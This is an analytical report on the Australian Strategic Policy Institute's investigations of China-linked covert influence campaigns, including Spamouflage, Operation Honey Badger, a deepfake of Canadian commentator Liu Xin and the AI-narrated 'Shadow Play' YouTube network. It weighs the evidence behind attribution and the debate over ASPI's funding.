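# The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's investigations of generative AI in Chinese-linked influence operations

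## How ASPI traces covert campaigns to China

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or silence critics abroad while hiding who is behind it. On social media, the operators usually use fake accounts to praise a government, attack its opponents or join another country's arguments while posing as locals. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has traced such operations to China since 2019. In 2023 and early 2024, it documented several whose operators had started using generative AI to make faces, voices and news presenters.

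The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 and still owns it. The Minister for Defence appoints its council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. Most of the work on influence operations came from ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC), which had become the Cyber, Technology and Security centre by November 2023.

Australia's Department of Defence is ASPI's largest funder. According to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), it supplied A$6.5 million of that year's A$14.3 million in funding, including a grant for a Washington office. ASPI's research on China, however, has relied on the US State Department. Zhang, Hoja and Latimore (2023) disclose that the State Department's Global Engagement Center paid for *Gaming public opinion*, the April 2023 study that explains ASPI's method most fully.

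That funding was disrupted in January 2025, when an executive order paused US foreign assistance and the State Department paused grants. Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s cuts bite* reported that ASPI had to suspend some of its China research as a result. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, drew on the Wall Street Journal to value the halted projects at about $1.2 million. *U.S. foreign-aid suspension is making scrutiny of China even harder* (Wong, 2025) listed think-tank studies of foreign influence operations more generally among the work at risk. It was hard for the US government to judge what it was losing, because the officials overseeing its projects against Chinese influence had never assessed results across the whole portfolio, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

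ASPI (2025) recorded about A$1.41 million from three State Department research grants in 2023–24, before deducting A$152,000 for a cancelled project. The next year the same grants provided about A$792,000. But one of them, for a project on "persuasive technology", grew from A$217,000 to A$557,000, and ASPI's output of cyber and technology reports rose from eight to ten. So the freeze stopped particular projects without closing the programme, at least in that financial year. Australian funding is also changing, as a government review recommended that ASPI compete for grants from 2027. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026) reported the launch of a Defence Strategic Policy Research Program in September 2026.

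### Spamouflage

Much of the activity ASPI has investigated belongs, or seems to belong, to Spamouflage, the largest known China-linked network of fake accounts. The analytics firm Graphika first called it "Spamouflage Dragon" because its fake or hijacked accounts posted mostly spam before turning to politics. Google and the cybersecurity firm Mandiant call it Dragonbridge.

The operation has been active since at least 2017, and its early targets were the kind of people Chinese police wanted. One was Guo Wengui, an exiled businessman and critic of the Communist Party. The most sustained campaign against him began five days after Interpol issued a notice for him at China's request. By 2019 the accounts were also attacking the protesters in Hong Kong. That August, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts from a wider network of around 200,000, Facebook removed five accounts, seven pages and three groups,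 and Google removed 210 YouTube channels. Twitter said it had reliable evidence of a state-backed operation. Facebook reported links to individuals associated with the Chinese government, while Google did not say who was behind the channels.

The network has since spread to at least 40 platforms and added languages including Urdu and Spanish. Zhang and colleagues describe a smear campaign against Australian and North American rare-earth mining companies, and misogynistic harassment of women of Asian descent who report or work on China. Some accounts impersonate real people, including Erin Chew, who works for an Asian Australian advocacy group. Others are stolen. In 2022 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found pro-Beijing messages on the verified account of a French member of parliament, which hijackers probably tied to Spamouflage had taken over.

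It is much less clear whether any of this persuades people. Zhang and colleagues call China's operations "increasingly effective" and report that newer accounts attract more genuine engagement than the early ones, which mostly interacted with each other. Their examples are less impressive. A Facebook post drew 60 shares, likes and comments, and one account's articles on a Chinese platform were each read at most seven times. A tweet with 461 replies had no likes, because other accounts in the network had written the replies.

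### Operation Honey Badger

*Gaming public opinion* follows one campaign in detail. On 23 February 2022 Pangu Lab, a team affiliated with the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, accused a group linked to the US National Security Agency of hacking institutions in many countries for a decade. Chinese officials and state media repeated the accusation, as did many accounts with Western names, some of which had been pushing similar claims since mid-2021. ASPI was looking for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the platforms' term for accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. It did not try to establish whether the hacking claims were true.

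The researchers began by collecting posts, partly by hand and partly with Meltwater, a commercial social media monitoring service. Their 2022 sample contained 3,560 tweets, 209 posts on website forums, 126 Reddit posts, 37 blog posts, 10 Facebook posts and 71 posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Nearly nine-tenths of these were tweets, so the findings are mostly about Twitter and provide very little evidence about Facebook.

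ASPI next looked for features the accounts shared with each other and with earlier Spamouflage campaigns. It found the same links and hashtags, memes in a similar style, personas of Western women and AI-generated profile pictures. Each of these is weak evidence on its own, since many ordinary spammers also use pictures of women. The accounts' histories are better evidence. Some had previously harassed journalists of Asian descent or attacked Guo, and some accounts making the hacking accusations appeared in data that Twitter released in October 2022, when it disclosed a takedown of a network from mainland China.

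The researchers then traced copied text to Chinese websites. Twitter accounts had posted an image of the text of an article about American wiretapping. By searching for the same pictures and phrases, Zhang and colleagues found more than 200 further accounts on Weibo and other Chinese platforms. They did not think ordinary Chinese users had simply picked the article up from Twitter, since hardly anyone there had engaged with it. That seems right, though it shows that the posts had a common origin, not who wrote them.

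ASPI next examined posting times. Most posts went up during the Beijing working week, and activity on Weibo paused around lunchtime, between noon and two. This suggests that people were posting as part of a job. The schedule is weaker evidence of where they were, because Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia keep the same time as Beijing. Tracing the activity to China therefore also requires the Chinese-language material and the links to earlier takedowns.

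The most revealing evidence was a browser tab that one operator carelessly left visible. The operators often made their pictures of text by taking screenshots of their own desktops, and one screenshot showed a tab for a spreadsheet whose title included the words "Operation Honey Badger" and "diffusion work report". The title began with "XX", which Chinese government templates use as a placeholder for a city's name. Zhang and colleagues therefore inferred that units in different cities may have been filing reports on the same campaign, and that government agencies may have named it. The title is good evidence that somebody was organising the work and counting the results, but it doesn't identify the operators' employer.

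In their appendix on method, the researchers concede that little public information exists about covert activity, that they relied on earlier reports being accurate and complete, and that they may have missed things in the very large datasets the platforms released. They conclude that they have probably underestimated China's capabilities. These limits all concern missed operations or evidence. The researchers give no error rate for wrongly including innocent or unrelated accounts in the network, and an outsider can't easily work one out.

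Zhang and colleagues also wrote that relying on behavioural patterns and accidental leaks was not "a viable long-term strategy" if the operators got better at disguise. They forecast that large language models, the AI systems that write text, would probably help the Communist Party run more operations and write more persuasive propaganda. A model can word the same message differently for each account, which leaves ASPI no copied paragraph to search for. This was still a prediction in April 2023, when the AI the researchers had identified in the Honey Badger accounts was in the profile pictures.

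### From Yancheng to the police

The accounts on Chinese platforms revealed more than those on Twitter because a Chinese rule has made the major platforms there display each user's location, based on internet address, since 2022. Several accounts were shown as being in Jiangsu, an east coast province. One Weibo user with a picture of Taylor Swift, who posted about CIA hacking, had also checked in on the site from Yancheng, a city in Jiangsu. Another account in the network, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, had looked up teachers' pay in two Yancheng counties and called the city "my hometown" under a post about a wedding there.

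There is therefore fairly good evidence that some operators were in Yancheng, but it was not the only location the researchers found. Using other geolocation tools, they placed eight more posts in Yancheng, eight in Nanjing, seven in Zhenjiang and five in Beijing. These counts alone are not enough to single out Yancheng.

The evidence linking the accounts to Yancheng's police is much weaker than the evidence linking them to the city. One account, which posted only about American surveillance, followed only Yancheng's traffic police. A second followed only the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and the ministry's newspaper. Using a list from ASPI, the Washington Post found a third whose profile picture looked like a police officer's selfie, and a fourth whose picture it matched to a police station in a county of Yancheng. These links are unlikely to all be coincidence,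 but they don't prove that the police ran the accounts, because anyone can follow a police account or upload a photograph of a police station.

Zhang and colleagues thought it "possible" that at least some of the operators belonged to the Yancheng Public Security Bureau, but said they could not be fully confident that the bureau or people tied to the ministry ran the accounts. They were more confident about Chinese police in general, judging that public-security bureaus were "probably" among the key actors behind Spamouflage. They based this partly on what Twitter and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already concluded, and on how many of the early campaigns had served police purposes.

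The researchers thought hired "internet commentators" were more likely than officers to have written most of the posts. The accounts posted during office hours, while Chinese officials who have commented covertly online in the past have usually done so outside them. The commentators would have worked either for the Yancheng branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, or for a contractor.

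The case against Qi An Xin is weaker still. Under an earlier name, the company signed a cooperation agreement with Yancheng's police, and it stood to gain customers from fear of American hacking. One Spamouflage account also shared a graphic from the Pangu Lab report with an unusual dark strip down one side. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this might be a screenshot taken while Pangu Lab was making the graphic, which would connect the lab to the network. They also suggested that the operator might simply have pasted the graphic into a word processor before sharing it. The evidence doesn't rule out that the accounts promoted the report without the company's involvement.

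### What Meta and the US Justice Department added

In the same month that ASPI published, the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass Chinese dissidents in the United States. Prosecutors alleged that the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, which worked with the ministry's Beijing bureau. No court has tried the case because the defendants are believed to be in China. If the allegations are true, Chinese police ran fake accounts against dissidents, as ASPI suspected, though prosecutors did not place any of the charged officers in Yancheng.

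In its August 2023 takedown, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to ASPI's *Meta’s ‘biggest single takedown’ removes Chinese influence campaign*, a news digest summarising the New York Times. Meta's researchers had traced one article as it spread from two blogging sites to Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and elsewhere within a day. The article blamed the United States for blowing up the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, wrote in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that the company could now treat activity on more than 50 apps as one operation, Spamouflage, which he linked to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

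This is the best outside support for ASPI's reading, because a platform can see how its users log in and from which devices, while ASPI had ten Facebook posts and whatever details the operators accidentally revealed. But Rosen's phrase is loose enough to cover serving officers, hired commentators or a contractor, and his statement names no city, bureau or company. It therefore supports ASPI's general claim about the police but adds no evidence for the specific claims about Yancheng and Qi An Xin.

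### The argument over ASPI's funders

China's government rejects ASPI's work altogether. According to China Daily, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the institute had no credibility and served its financial backers, among whom she listed the US Department of Defense, diplomatic agencies and arms manufacturers. China has an obvious reason to say this, since it is the party ASPI accuses. Of the funding she referred to, the State Department grants are much more significant than the money from arms manufacturers or the Department of Defense. Defence companies provided 2.8 per cent of ASPI's revenue in 2024–25, and the previous year's accounts list A$1,284 in travel costs under the US Department of Defense.

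ASPI also has critics in Australia. In a 2024 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), James Laurenceson questioned whether taxpayers were getting good value from the A$35.5 million in base funding that ASPI had received from the Department of Defence since 2018. He also took up the complaint that its coverage of China is "one-eyed". ASPI's executive director, Justin Bassi, had replied that the coverage reflects the institute's role as a national security research body, but Laurenceson found this disingenuous. In *What are think tanks for?*, a podcast episode recorded in October 2026, Lim still introduced ASPI as a source of important research that attracts controversy over its partisanship and independence.

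ASPI responds that it is transparent and that nobody dictates its conclusions. In an opening statement to an Australian Senate hearing, it pointed to its published list of funders and its non-partisan charter, and said its analysts write in their own names because the institute holds no views of its own. ASPI also says that reviewers inside and outside the institute check its research, and that having a range of funders protects its independence.

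The last of these is the weakest. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by China Daily, reported that US government grants made up roughly 10 to 12 per cent of ASPI's funding but had paid for about 70 per cent of its China research since 2019. If that is right, one funder has dominated ASPI's China research, even though the institute as a whole has many. *Gaming public opinion* is an awkward example, because the US government paid for this study of accounts that were accusing the US government of hacking.

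Disclosure helps more because it comes with evidence that readers can check. ASPI archived many of the posts, published the screenshots and explained its interpretation, so a sceptic can reject the traffic-police clue and still accept the copied article as evidence. Twitter had called the network state-backed years before this grant, and Meta used data ASPI did not have to reach its view that Chinese law enforcement was involved. Beijing hardly sees these American companies as neutral, but their findings do not depend on who funds ASPI.

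A funder can also shape research by choosing the subject, and confirmation from Meta can't rule that out. If Washington pays for studies of Chinese networks, more of them will be done, however honest each one is. Other researchers, at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, have exposed a covert network linked to the US military. Zhang and colleagues discuss that exposé and object to such methods whichever side uses them. They came across it because Chinese state media and at least one likely Spamouflage account were sharing it.

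## Fake faces and a face swap in Australia and Canada, 2023

Three months after *Gaming public opinion* came out, ASPI reported that similar accounts had joined arguments about Australian politics. In *China’s cyber interference narrows in on Australian politics and policy*, Zhang and Cave (2023) described a network on Twitter, YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, Instagram and blogs and judged it "likely" to be part of a Chinese Communist Party campaign. On Twitter, the accounts often used #auspol, the usual hashtag for Australian politics, and #QandA, the hashtag of a television discussion programme.

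The accounts posted about the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, allegations of rape and bullying in Parliament House, mortgage stress and how banks treat regional Australia. Some of this was false, but some was true and some came from real Australians. In December 2022 Rob Baillieu, the son of a former state premier, tweeted about the referendum, and accounts in the network were still copying his tweet in July 2023. Copying means operators don't have to learn to write like locals. It also makes the posts a poor guide to who is behind them, since many Australians have the same complaints about their banks.

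Most of the accounts got little or no engagement, but the Commonwealth Bank's official account replied to one that complained about branch closures, and a business owner with more than 22,000 followers answered one that had four. Zhang and Cave thought such contact was increasing, though they gave examples rather than a count.

### What a generated face offers

Many of the accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. The older method is to steal a photograph, but a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, may identify the real person in it. Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) Canada, the foreign ministry unit that monitors foreign disinformation, found a stolen photograph in a later Spamouflage campaign. RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* identified the face on one account as that of Anastasia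 Cebulska, a Belarusian model working in China.

A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so a reverse image search has no original to find and nobody can complain that their photo was stolen. An operator can also generate a new face for every account, but operators don't always do so. RRM Canada found the same picture on at least four accounts.

A shared image style can help researchers identify a network, even when the pictures differ. The Australian accounts used generated artwork, animals and horse riders as well as faces, and a researcher familiar with these images can look for other accounts with similar ones. An unrelated spammer can use the same image generator, so ASPI again checked the accounts' histories too. Zhang and Cave found that the accounts had previously attacked Guo Wengui, the exiled businessman, and Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist, which was unusual for accounts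 presenting themselves as Australians worried about mortgages.

### The casino accounts

ASPI also looked into where the operators got their accounts. *China's cyber interference and transnational crime groups in Southeast Asia* (2023), published the same day on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, traced some of the accounts to a Twitter network advertising Warner International Casino. It described Warner as an illegal online gambling platform with links to Chinese organised crime, apparently connected to a casino in northern Myanmar.

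Some of the similarities are weak evidence. Accounts in both networks used AI-generated artworks that looked alike and cartoons from the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a series popular with cryptocurrency spammers. An account called "Neda", which posted under #auspol and #QandA, was a closer match because it had the same profile picture and cover photo as a casino account.

The best evidence that the accounts were linked was in their first tweets. One casino account, JeremyGallache6, began with a sentence that broke off in the middle of a word and seemed to be a machine translation from Mandarin. Dozens of other accounts began with the same text, cut off at the same letter, which is less likely to be a coincidence than two accounts using the same cartoon ape. ASPI said that these accounts had also posted party propaganda.

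The Australian Citizens Party, a minor party and a persistent critic of ASPI, replied that ASPI's standards of evidence were "very low". The party had a stake because Zhang and Cave had named it as an organisation whose views the accounts promoted. Still, it made a good point about the casino article. The only propaganda it could find there was half a sentence about a Communist Party meeting, which it traced to the defunct website of the China Geological Survey. That looks more like filler scraped from the web than an attempt to persuade anyone.

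The party also objected that most of the accounts replying to its tweets had praised Marco Rubio, then a US senator and a prominent critic of Beijing, whom a Chinese state network would seem unlikely to praise. The party didn't name the accounts, so the claim is hard to check. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Hub Brief*, later found that Spamouflage had been targeting Rubio since his 2022 re-election campaign. According to Lyons, who covered their study for The Register, at least 6,500 accounts posted more than 20,000 messages about him, almost all on the morning of election day. Posts about Rubio from the network are therefore unsurprising, but those messages attacked him, so they don't explain the praise.

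The shared pictures and first tweets are fairly good evidence that some of the political accounts and the casino accounts came from the same supply, but they don't show how the political operators got the accounts. ASPI suggested that Chinese security services might be buying accounts from criminal networks, or that both might be using the same contractors. A dealer who sold accounts in bulk to anyone who paid would leave the same traces. Zhang and Cave went further, writing that the findings "provide evidence" that the Chinese government was acquiring personas from criminal organisations, directly or indirectly, but nothing in the indicators shows a deal between the two.

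*A Consideration of Coordinated Behaviour in the #AUKUS Conversation on X* (Graham, Linvill and colleagues, 2023) applied stricter tests of coordination to 256,655 tweets from March 2023 about AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of its methods connected two accounts only if both had done the same thing, such as sharing a link, within 60 seconds of each other at least twice. The study also found ten accounts that had posted the same five messages in the same order, which is much stronger evidence of coordination than a similar picture.

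The researchers found seven coordinated networks, none of them pro-Beijing. One of the largest, with more than 600 accounts, supported the Indian government and attacked China. ASPI was writing four months later about a much wider range of subjects, and Chinese operators could have evaded this test by spacing out their posts, so the finding doesn't refute ASPI. But AUKUS was on ASPI's list of subjects, and at least in March, Chinese accounts did not stand out on that subject. The researchers planned to sell their method, so their claims about its accuracy call for caution, but that gave them little reason to overlook a Chinese network.

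### Liu Xin's face in Canada

On 7 August 2023 another network began attacking Canadian politicians. *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians* (2023), published in ASPI's The Strategist, describes about 2,000 accounts and more than 15,000 posts in English, French and Mandarin on Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). The accounts targeted at least 50 Liberal and Conservative politicians, and about a quarter of the posts mentioned the Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau. They flooded the replies to politicians' posts, calling them corrupt, racist or unfaithful, and sometimes mentioning their children. One accused a politician of "sex transactions", a phrase that suggests machine translation or a writer whose first language wasn't English.

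The accounts attributed these accusations to Liu Xin, a commentator near Vancouver who took part in China's 1989 democracy movement and has more than 160,000 subscribers on YouTube. In one video, a man with Liu's face and voice sat in front of a backdrop like Liu's and said that Trudeau "loves pornography". ASPI judged that the voice was fake and that the video was a face swap, in which AI puts one person's face on another's body.

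The researchers found signs of the face swap by comparing the deepfake with Liu's real videos. At about 23 and 28 seconds, the chin slipped out of line with the face underneath, and at 26 seconds the picture glitched. The face also lacked Liu's wrinkles, blemishes and usual expressions. ASPI called the deepfake "sophisticated", which is hard to reconcile with its own remarks about the poor sound and editing.

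In an interview with The Canadian Press, published by CKPG Today as *China critic says he’s the target of deepfake ‘spamouflage’ attack by Beijing* (2023), Liu denied making the remarks. RRM Canada counted three such videos and called them likely deepfakes in its internal report, *Probable PRC “Spamouflage” Campaign Targets Dozens of Canadian MPs in Disinformation Campaign* (2023). It also found no criticism of Canadian politicians on Liu's official YouTube and Twitter accounts.

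It is harder to establish who made the fakes. The accounts tended to post between 9 am and 9 pm Beijing time, and some had spread disinformation before. "Esther Walter", which attacked both Trudeau and Liu, had earlier posted disinformation about wastewater from Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant and used a hashtag connected with the theory that an American weapon caused Hawaii's wildfires. Microsoft told RRM Canada that it had tracked the same network posting about Fukushima. ASPI concluded that the network was "highly likely" to be Spamouflage. If so, it said, this was the first publicly known case of the Chinese Communist Party using an AI face swap in a campaign aimed abroad.

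### What Canada and the platforms did

Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, published its findings on 23 October, a day before ASPI. *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects Spamouflage campaign targeting Members of Parliament* (2023) connected the campaign to China and credited ASPI with informing the assessment, so Canada's agreement with ASPI is not wholly independent. But RRM Canada also collected its own data, where it found 25 targeted MPs besides the 21 already identified, and consulted Microsoft and an intelligence partner.

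The Canadian government gave two accounts of how it discovered the campaign. Its *October 23 Statement on Spamouflage* (2024), a set of briefing notes for officials, credits RRM Canada's regular monitoring in August. RRM Canada's internal report instead describes a notice from its counterparts on 5 September. The government's answer to a parliamentary question, on openparliament.ca (2023), also says RRM Canada first became aware of the activity on 5 September. It adds that 47 MPs were targeted and that notifications began on 23 October, after further consultations. Officials briefed Liu that day, more than five weeks after RRM Canada had concluded that he was being seriously harmed.

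Canada complained to the Chinese ambassador and notified the platforms. Its public statement said the platforms had removed "much" of the network, while the briefing notes said "most", and neither gave a figure. China's foreign ministry responded that Ottawa "confuses black with white", according to SecurityWeek. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, quoted a Chinese embassy spokesperson who said Beijing had never meddled in another country's affairs.

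Google took down some related material, though probably not because of the Canadian investigation. Its *TAG Bulletin* (2023) for the third quarter lists 14 YouTube channels and three blogs that the company removed in September for attacking Chinese dissidents and ASPI. Google linked them to China and called its findings "similar" to ASPI's, without saying which ASPI report it meant.

The July article on Australia fits best. In it, Zhang and Cave described hundreds of YouTube videos attacking ASPI, as well as abuse of critics of Beijing such as the artist Badiucao and the researcher Vicky Xu. ASPI's Canadian article came out after the removals, and Google's entry doesn't mention Canadian politicians. The dates alone aren't conclusive, because Google last updated the bulletin in November. If the July article is the right one, Google has supported ASPI's findings about the attacks on the institute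 and the dissidents, but not those about the #auspol accounts or the casino.

Google's next *TAG Bulletin* (Huntley, 2024) lists more than 8,000 further YouTube channels linked to China. No entry mentions Liu or the Canadian campaign, so readers cannot tell whether any of these channels carried the fake videos of him.

### Harassment and the size of the audience

Hardly anyone saw the Canadian posts. The video of Liu talking about pornography had a little over 100 views, and RRM Canada reported that most posts had between zero and five. It therefore judged the effect on MPs to be low, but the effect on Liu to be "likely very high", because he had probably received hundreds of thousands of alerts in a month. When officials asked how severe the harm was, Termorshuizen repeated both judgements in a foreign ministry email, *Spamouflage* (2023).

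The released version of RRM Canada's report gives no calculation for the number of alerts, which is hard to reconcile with ASPI's count of 15,000 posts unless most of the alerts came from likes, tags and posts about Liu alone. But even one alert for each post ASPI counted would have meant more than 400 a day.

A notification reaches its target even if nobody else reads the post, so view counts, which mostly measure how many other people saw it, are the wrong measure here. The campaign also didn't need to convince the Canadian public in order to isolate Liu, since RRM Canada thought one aim was to get MPs to distance themselves from him. Liu compared this to a Chinese saying about killing with a borrowed knife.

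ASPI's *Covert CCP social media accounts bolster China’s united front work in Canada* (2023), published in The Strategist, describes accounts, many of them with AI-generated faces, that promoted an article revealing the real name of "Teacher Li". Li is a Chinese painter in Italy who had shared news of the 2022 protests in China and was trying to hide his identity. Exposing his name may put him at risk even if only one hostile person reads the article.

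A small audience doesn't prove that harassment was the aim, because a failed smear would also have few views. ASPI acknowledged that the operators' intent was ambiguous. The network kept attacking Liu after the posts about politicians subsided in September, which is a better reason to think he was the target. Liu said the videos had taken an emotional toll and put him "under tremendous pressure", but that he would keep criticising the Chinese authorities.

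A second, larger campaign began on 31 August 2024. It used deepfakes of the same commentator and targeted nine other Chinese-speaking commentators in Canada, this time with a website that published their home addresses and phone numbers. Dozens of accounts posted sexually explicit deepfake photos of one of them. RRM Canada attributed the campaign to China with high confidence and counted 100 to 200 new posts a day. Nearly all of the posts on X had no more than 30 views. Some of the accounts said that the commentator "deserves to die". Global Affairs Canada said in *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025) that platforms had removed some of the material, but new accounts kept appearing.

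## Shadow Play: AI-narrated YouTube channels praising China, 2023

*Shadow Play*, published by ASPI in December 2023 and written by Jacinta Keast and colleagues, describes a network of at least 30 YouTube channels aimed at English speakers. The channels had published more than 4,500 videos since about the middle of 2022 and had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Unlike most of the accounts in Australia and Canada, they seemed to have found an audience, and *Shadow Play* suggests the network might be one of the most successful China-related influence operations on social media.

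The channels averaged about 4 million views each, or about 26,700 per video. These averages could reflect steady interest or a few popular videos among thousands that hardly anyone watched.

ASPI sorted the videos into six narratives. The two most common were that China was winning its technology war with the United States and that it was winning the competition for rare earths and critical minerals. The others were that the United States was heading for collapse and its alliances were breaking up, that China and Russia were responsible powers, that the dollar and the US economy were weak, and that other countries trusted China to build huge infrastructure projects.

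Some of the content was false. Several channels announced that China had made a 1-nanometre chip without a lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds* noted that the industry didn't expect such chips in commercial devices for another decade. A New York Times article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Pro-China YouTube Network Used AI to Malign US Report Finds*, mentions another false claim, that some Southeast Asian countries had adopted the yuan as their currency.

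Most of the videos were video essays, which present an argument through narration and images. The operators generated the narration with text-to-speech software and laid it over stock images and computer renderings. Some channels also had an AI avatar, a computer-generated presenter that reads a script aloud. The network used avatars from the British company Synthesia, and one channel used an avatar from the Chinese technology company Sogou. ASPI believed this was the first time an influence operation had used a Chinese company's avatar.

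With these tools, an operator can publish in English without speaking it or showing anyone's face. Keast told the New York Times that AI made it possible to produce persuasive content at scale and at very little cost. That explains the number of videos better than their viewership. Some viewers complained in the comments that the voices sounded artificial.

### From one X post to 30 channels

ASPI came across the network in late October 2023 through an X account that probably belonged to a real person. The user had shared a video from the YouTube channel Deepin Moments about Iran switching on access to BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS. According to Cyber Daily's *Massive Chinese disinformation campaign uncovered on YouTube* (2023), which quotes the study at length, the user posted the video within hours of its release, and the post drew more than 200,000 views.

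The researchers searched three years of online content and found no earlier trace of the story. They looked for other posts about BeiDou and followed the video as it spread, which led them to a few more channels. To find the rest, they opened a new YouTube account with no viewing history and trained its recommendations on videos from the channels they already knew. YouTube then suggested other channels with similar subjects and production.

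Using recommendations is an efficient way to find similar channels, but their similarity is then poor evidence that they share an owner. A recommendation system predicts what a viewer will want to watch next, so it would group 30 rival channels about Chinese technology as readily as 30 channels with one owner. For stronger evidence, ASPI compared the channels' thumbnails (the still images that advertise videos), search keywords and footage.

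Its best example is four videos about the sale of Chinese buses to Nicaragua, one each from the channels Current Insight, Global Visionary, China Secrets and Insider Project. The same English-language news page appeared thirty seconds into each video. Independent creators would be very unlikely to show the same page at the same moment, even if they all happened to cover the sale. Cyber Daily took the videos to be versions of a single original, slightly re-edited to get past spam detection.

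Three of the channels could also have stolen the video from the fourth. Upload times would help decide between these explanations. Many of the network's videos were uploaded within a similar time window, which is consistent with a common producer, but that finding is about the network in general, not the bus videos.

Other channels shared a title sequence or the same rendering of a bombed-out Palestinian building. Several listed each other's names among their keywords, which is weaker evidence because a creator can tag a popular rival to attract its viewers. Asian Quicktake's earlier use of the name "Vision of China", which belonged to another channel in the network, is stronger evidence. Together, these details make it likely that much of the network had the same producer, or at least bought its videos from the same supplier.

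### A state campaign or a content farm?

ASPI thought the operator probably spoke Mandarin but couldn't match the operator's behaviour to that of any known state actor. Its preliminary view was that the operator could be a company working "under some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement".

Other statements were firmer. According to Cyber Daily, the full study called state direction or support "likely", and Keast told Radio Free Asia that the campaign was "probably" state-directed or state-supported, and run by a contractor or a patriotic company. The Record's *Pro-China influence operation gained YouTube following, researchers find* stressed that the researchers hadn't been able to name a known operator. "Encouragement" could also describe either a company with informal instructions from an official or one that had merely listened to Xi Jinping's calls to tell good stories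 about China.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the channels belonged to a commercial content farm, a business that mass-produces cheap videos for advertising money. Such a business might praise Chinese technology because videos that do so attract clicks.

ASPI found that some titles and scripts seemed to be direct translations of common Chinese phrases and company names. This is good evidence that somebody started from Chinese text, but weaker evidence that the operator spoke Mandarin, since anyone can put an article through translation software and have an artificial voice read the result.

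Keast also said that many of the stories had most likely first appeared in mainland Chinese media. A Chinese reader would find these stories more easily than a foreigner would, but they would also give a content farm a steady supply of cheerful technology news that its English-language competitors hadn't covered. The two clues are not really independent either, because translating a mainland article would produce both.

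Keast argued that the operator was not purely commercial, mainly because it had made so little effort to earn money. One channel had accepted money from US and Canadian companies to support its videos, and advertisements from Western companies occasionally ran on the network. She would have expected a business to do more, and to improve the voices that viewers complained about.

This is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can see only some of a channel's income. Later evidence also weakens the argument about quality. In March 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an Atlantic Council group that investigates online disinformation, published *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, which describes 26 channels in English and Russian, mostly covering the war in Ukraine. At least one had left a language model's suggestions for further edits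 in its video descriptions. The network still had more than 1.8 billion views, so sloppy production doesn't show that an operator is uninterested in traffic.

The evidence that these 26 channels worked together is at least as good as ASPI's. They published nearly identical videos, some of which carried another channel's branding. Eight stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. DFRLab named no operator and could not determine whether the channels received advertising revenue, although advertisements ran on their videos. The coordination is evidence that the channels had a common producer, but it doesn't establish who that producer is or what it wants.

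Audiences in the same study varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one channel. One channel had over a billion views, more than half of the network's total, while the smallest had 13 subscribers.

A channel with a consistent political message may still be run for profit. In *Artificial Applause*, Li found more than a dozen YouTube channels with AI-generated videos praising Taiwan and criticising China. In one, an invented European Union diplomat predicted that Taiwan would join the United Nations. Li could not establish the motive, but suggested that the operators might want streaming revenue and donations from viewers who enjoyed the stories. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reported on a business in the United States that reached millions of people with nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats.

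These examples came after Shadow Play, and AI content farms were probably less common when its first channels began publishing in 2022. But similar businesses were active soon afterwards. DFRLab's *Fringe YouTube channels promote pro-Kremlin narratives in Africa* (2024) examined 20 channels with near-identical scripts, possible AI narration and flattering stories about Russia. The researchers used domain registrations, email addresses and an advertising code to connect one channel to a company in South Africa and another to a marketing agency in Cameroon. They concluded that some of the channels were run to make money.

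Those 20 channels had more than 400 million views, an average of over 20 million each, which is about five times the Shadow Play average. The Shadow Play network's audience was unusually large for a covert Chinese campaign, but not for this kind of YouTube channel.

The four videos about the Nicaraguan bus sale slightly favour ASPI's interpretation. A business chasing clicks would have better subjects, whereas somebody with a brief to promote Chinese exports might well choose this one. The Sogou avatar also supports ASPI's interpretation, though it appeared on only one channel. This evidence is too weak to show confidently whether the channels were run by a content farm that liked pro-China stories or a contractor whose client wanted them.

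### What YouTube and Synthesia did

ASPI sent its findings to YouTube on 7 December 2023. By the next day, YouTube had removed 19 channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam. The first group of removals supports ASPI's finding that the channels were coordinated, but the spam removals are weaker evidence, since a channel can break spam rules without belonging to a covert network.

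YouTube told the New York Times that it had "invested heavily in robust systems" to detect influence operations proactively. R Street Institute's *China Uses AI-Generated Videos to Undermine U.S. Hegemony* credited unnatural pauses and grammatical mistakes with helping YouTube find and remove the videos. ASPI's message seems to have mattered more, since the channels had been publishing for well over a year and YouTube removed most of them within a day of receiving it.

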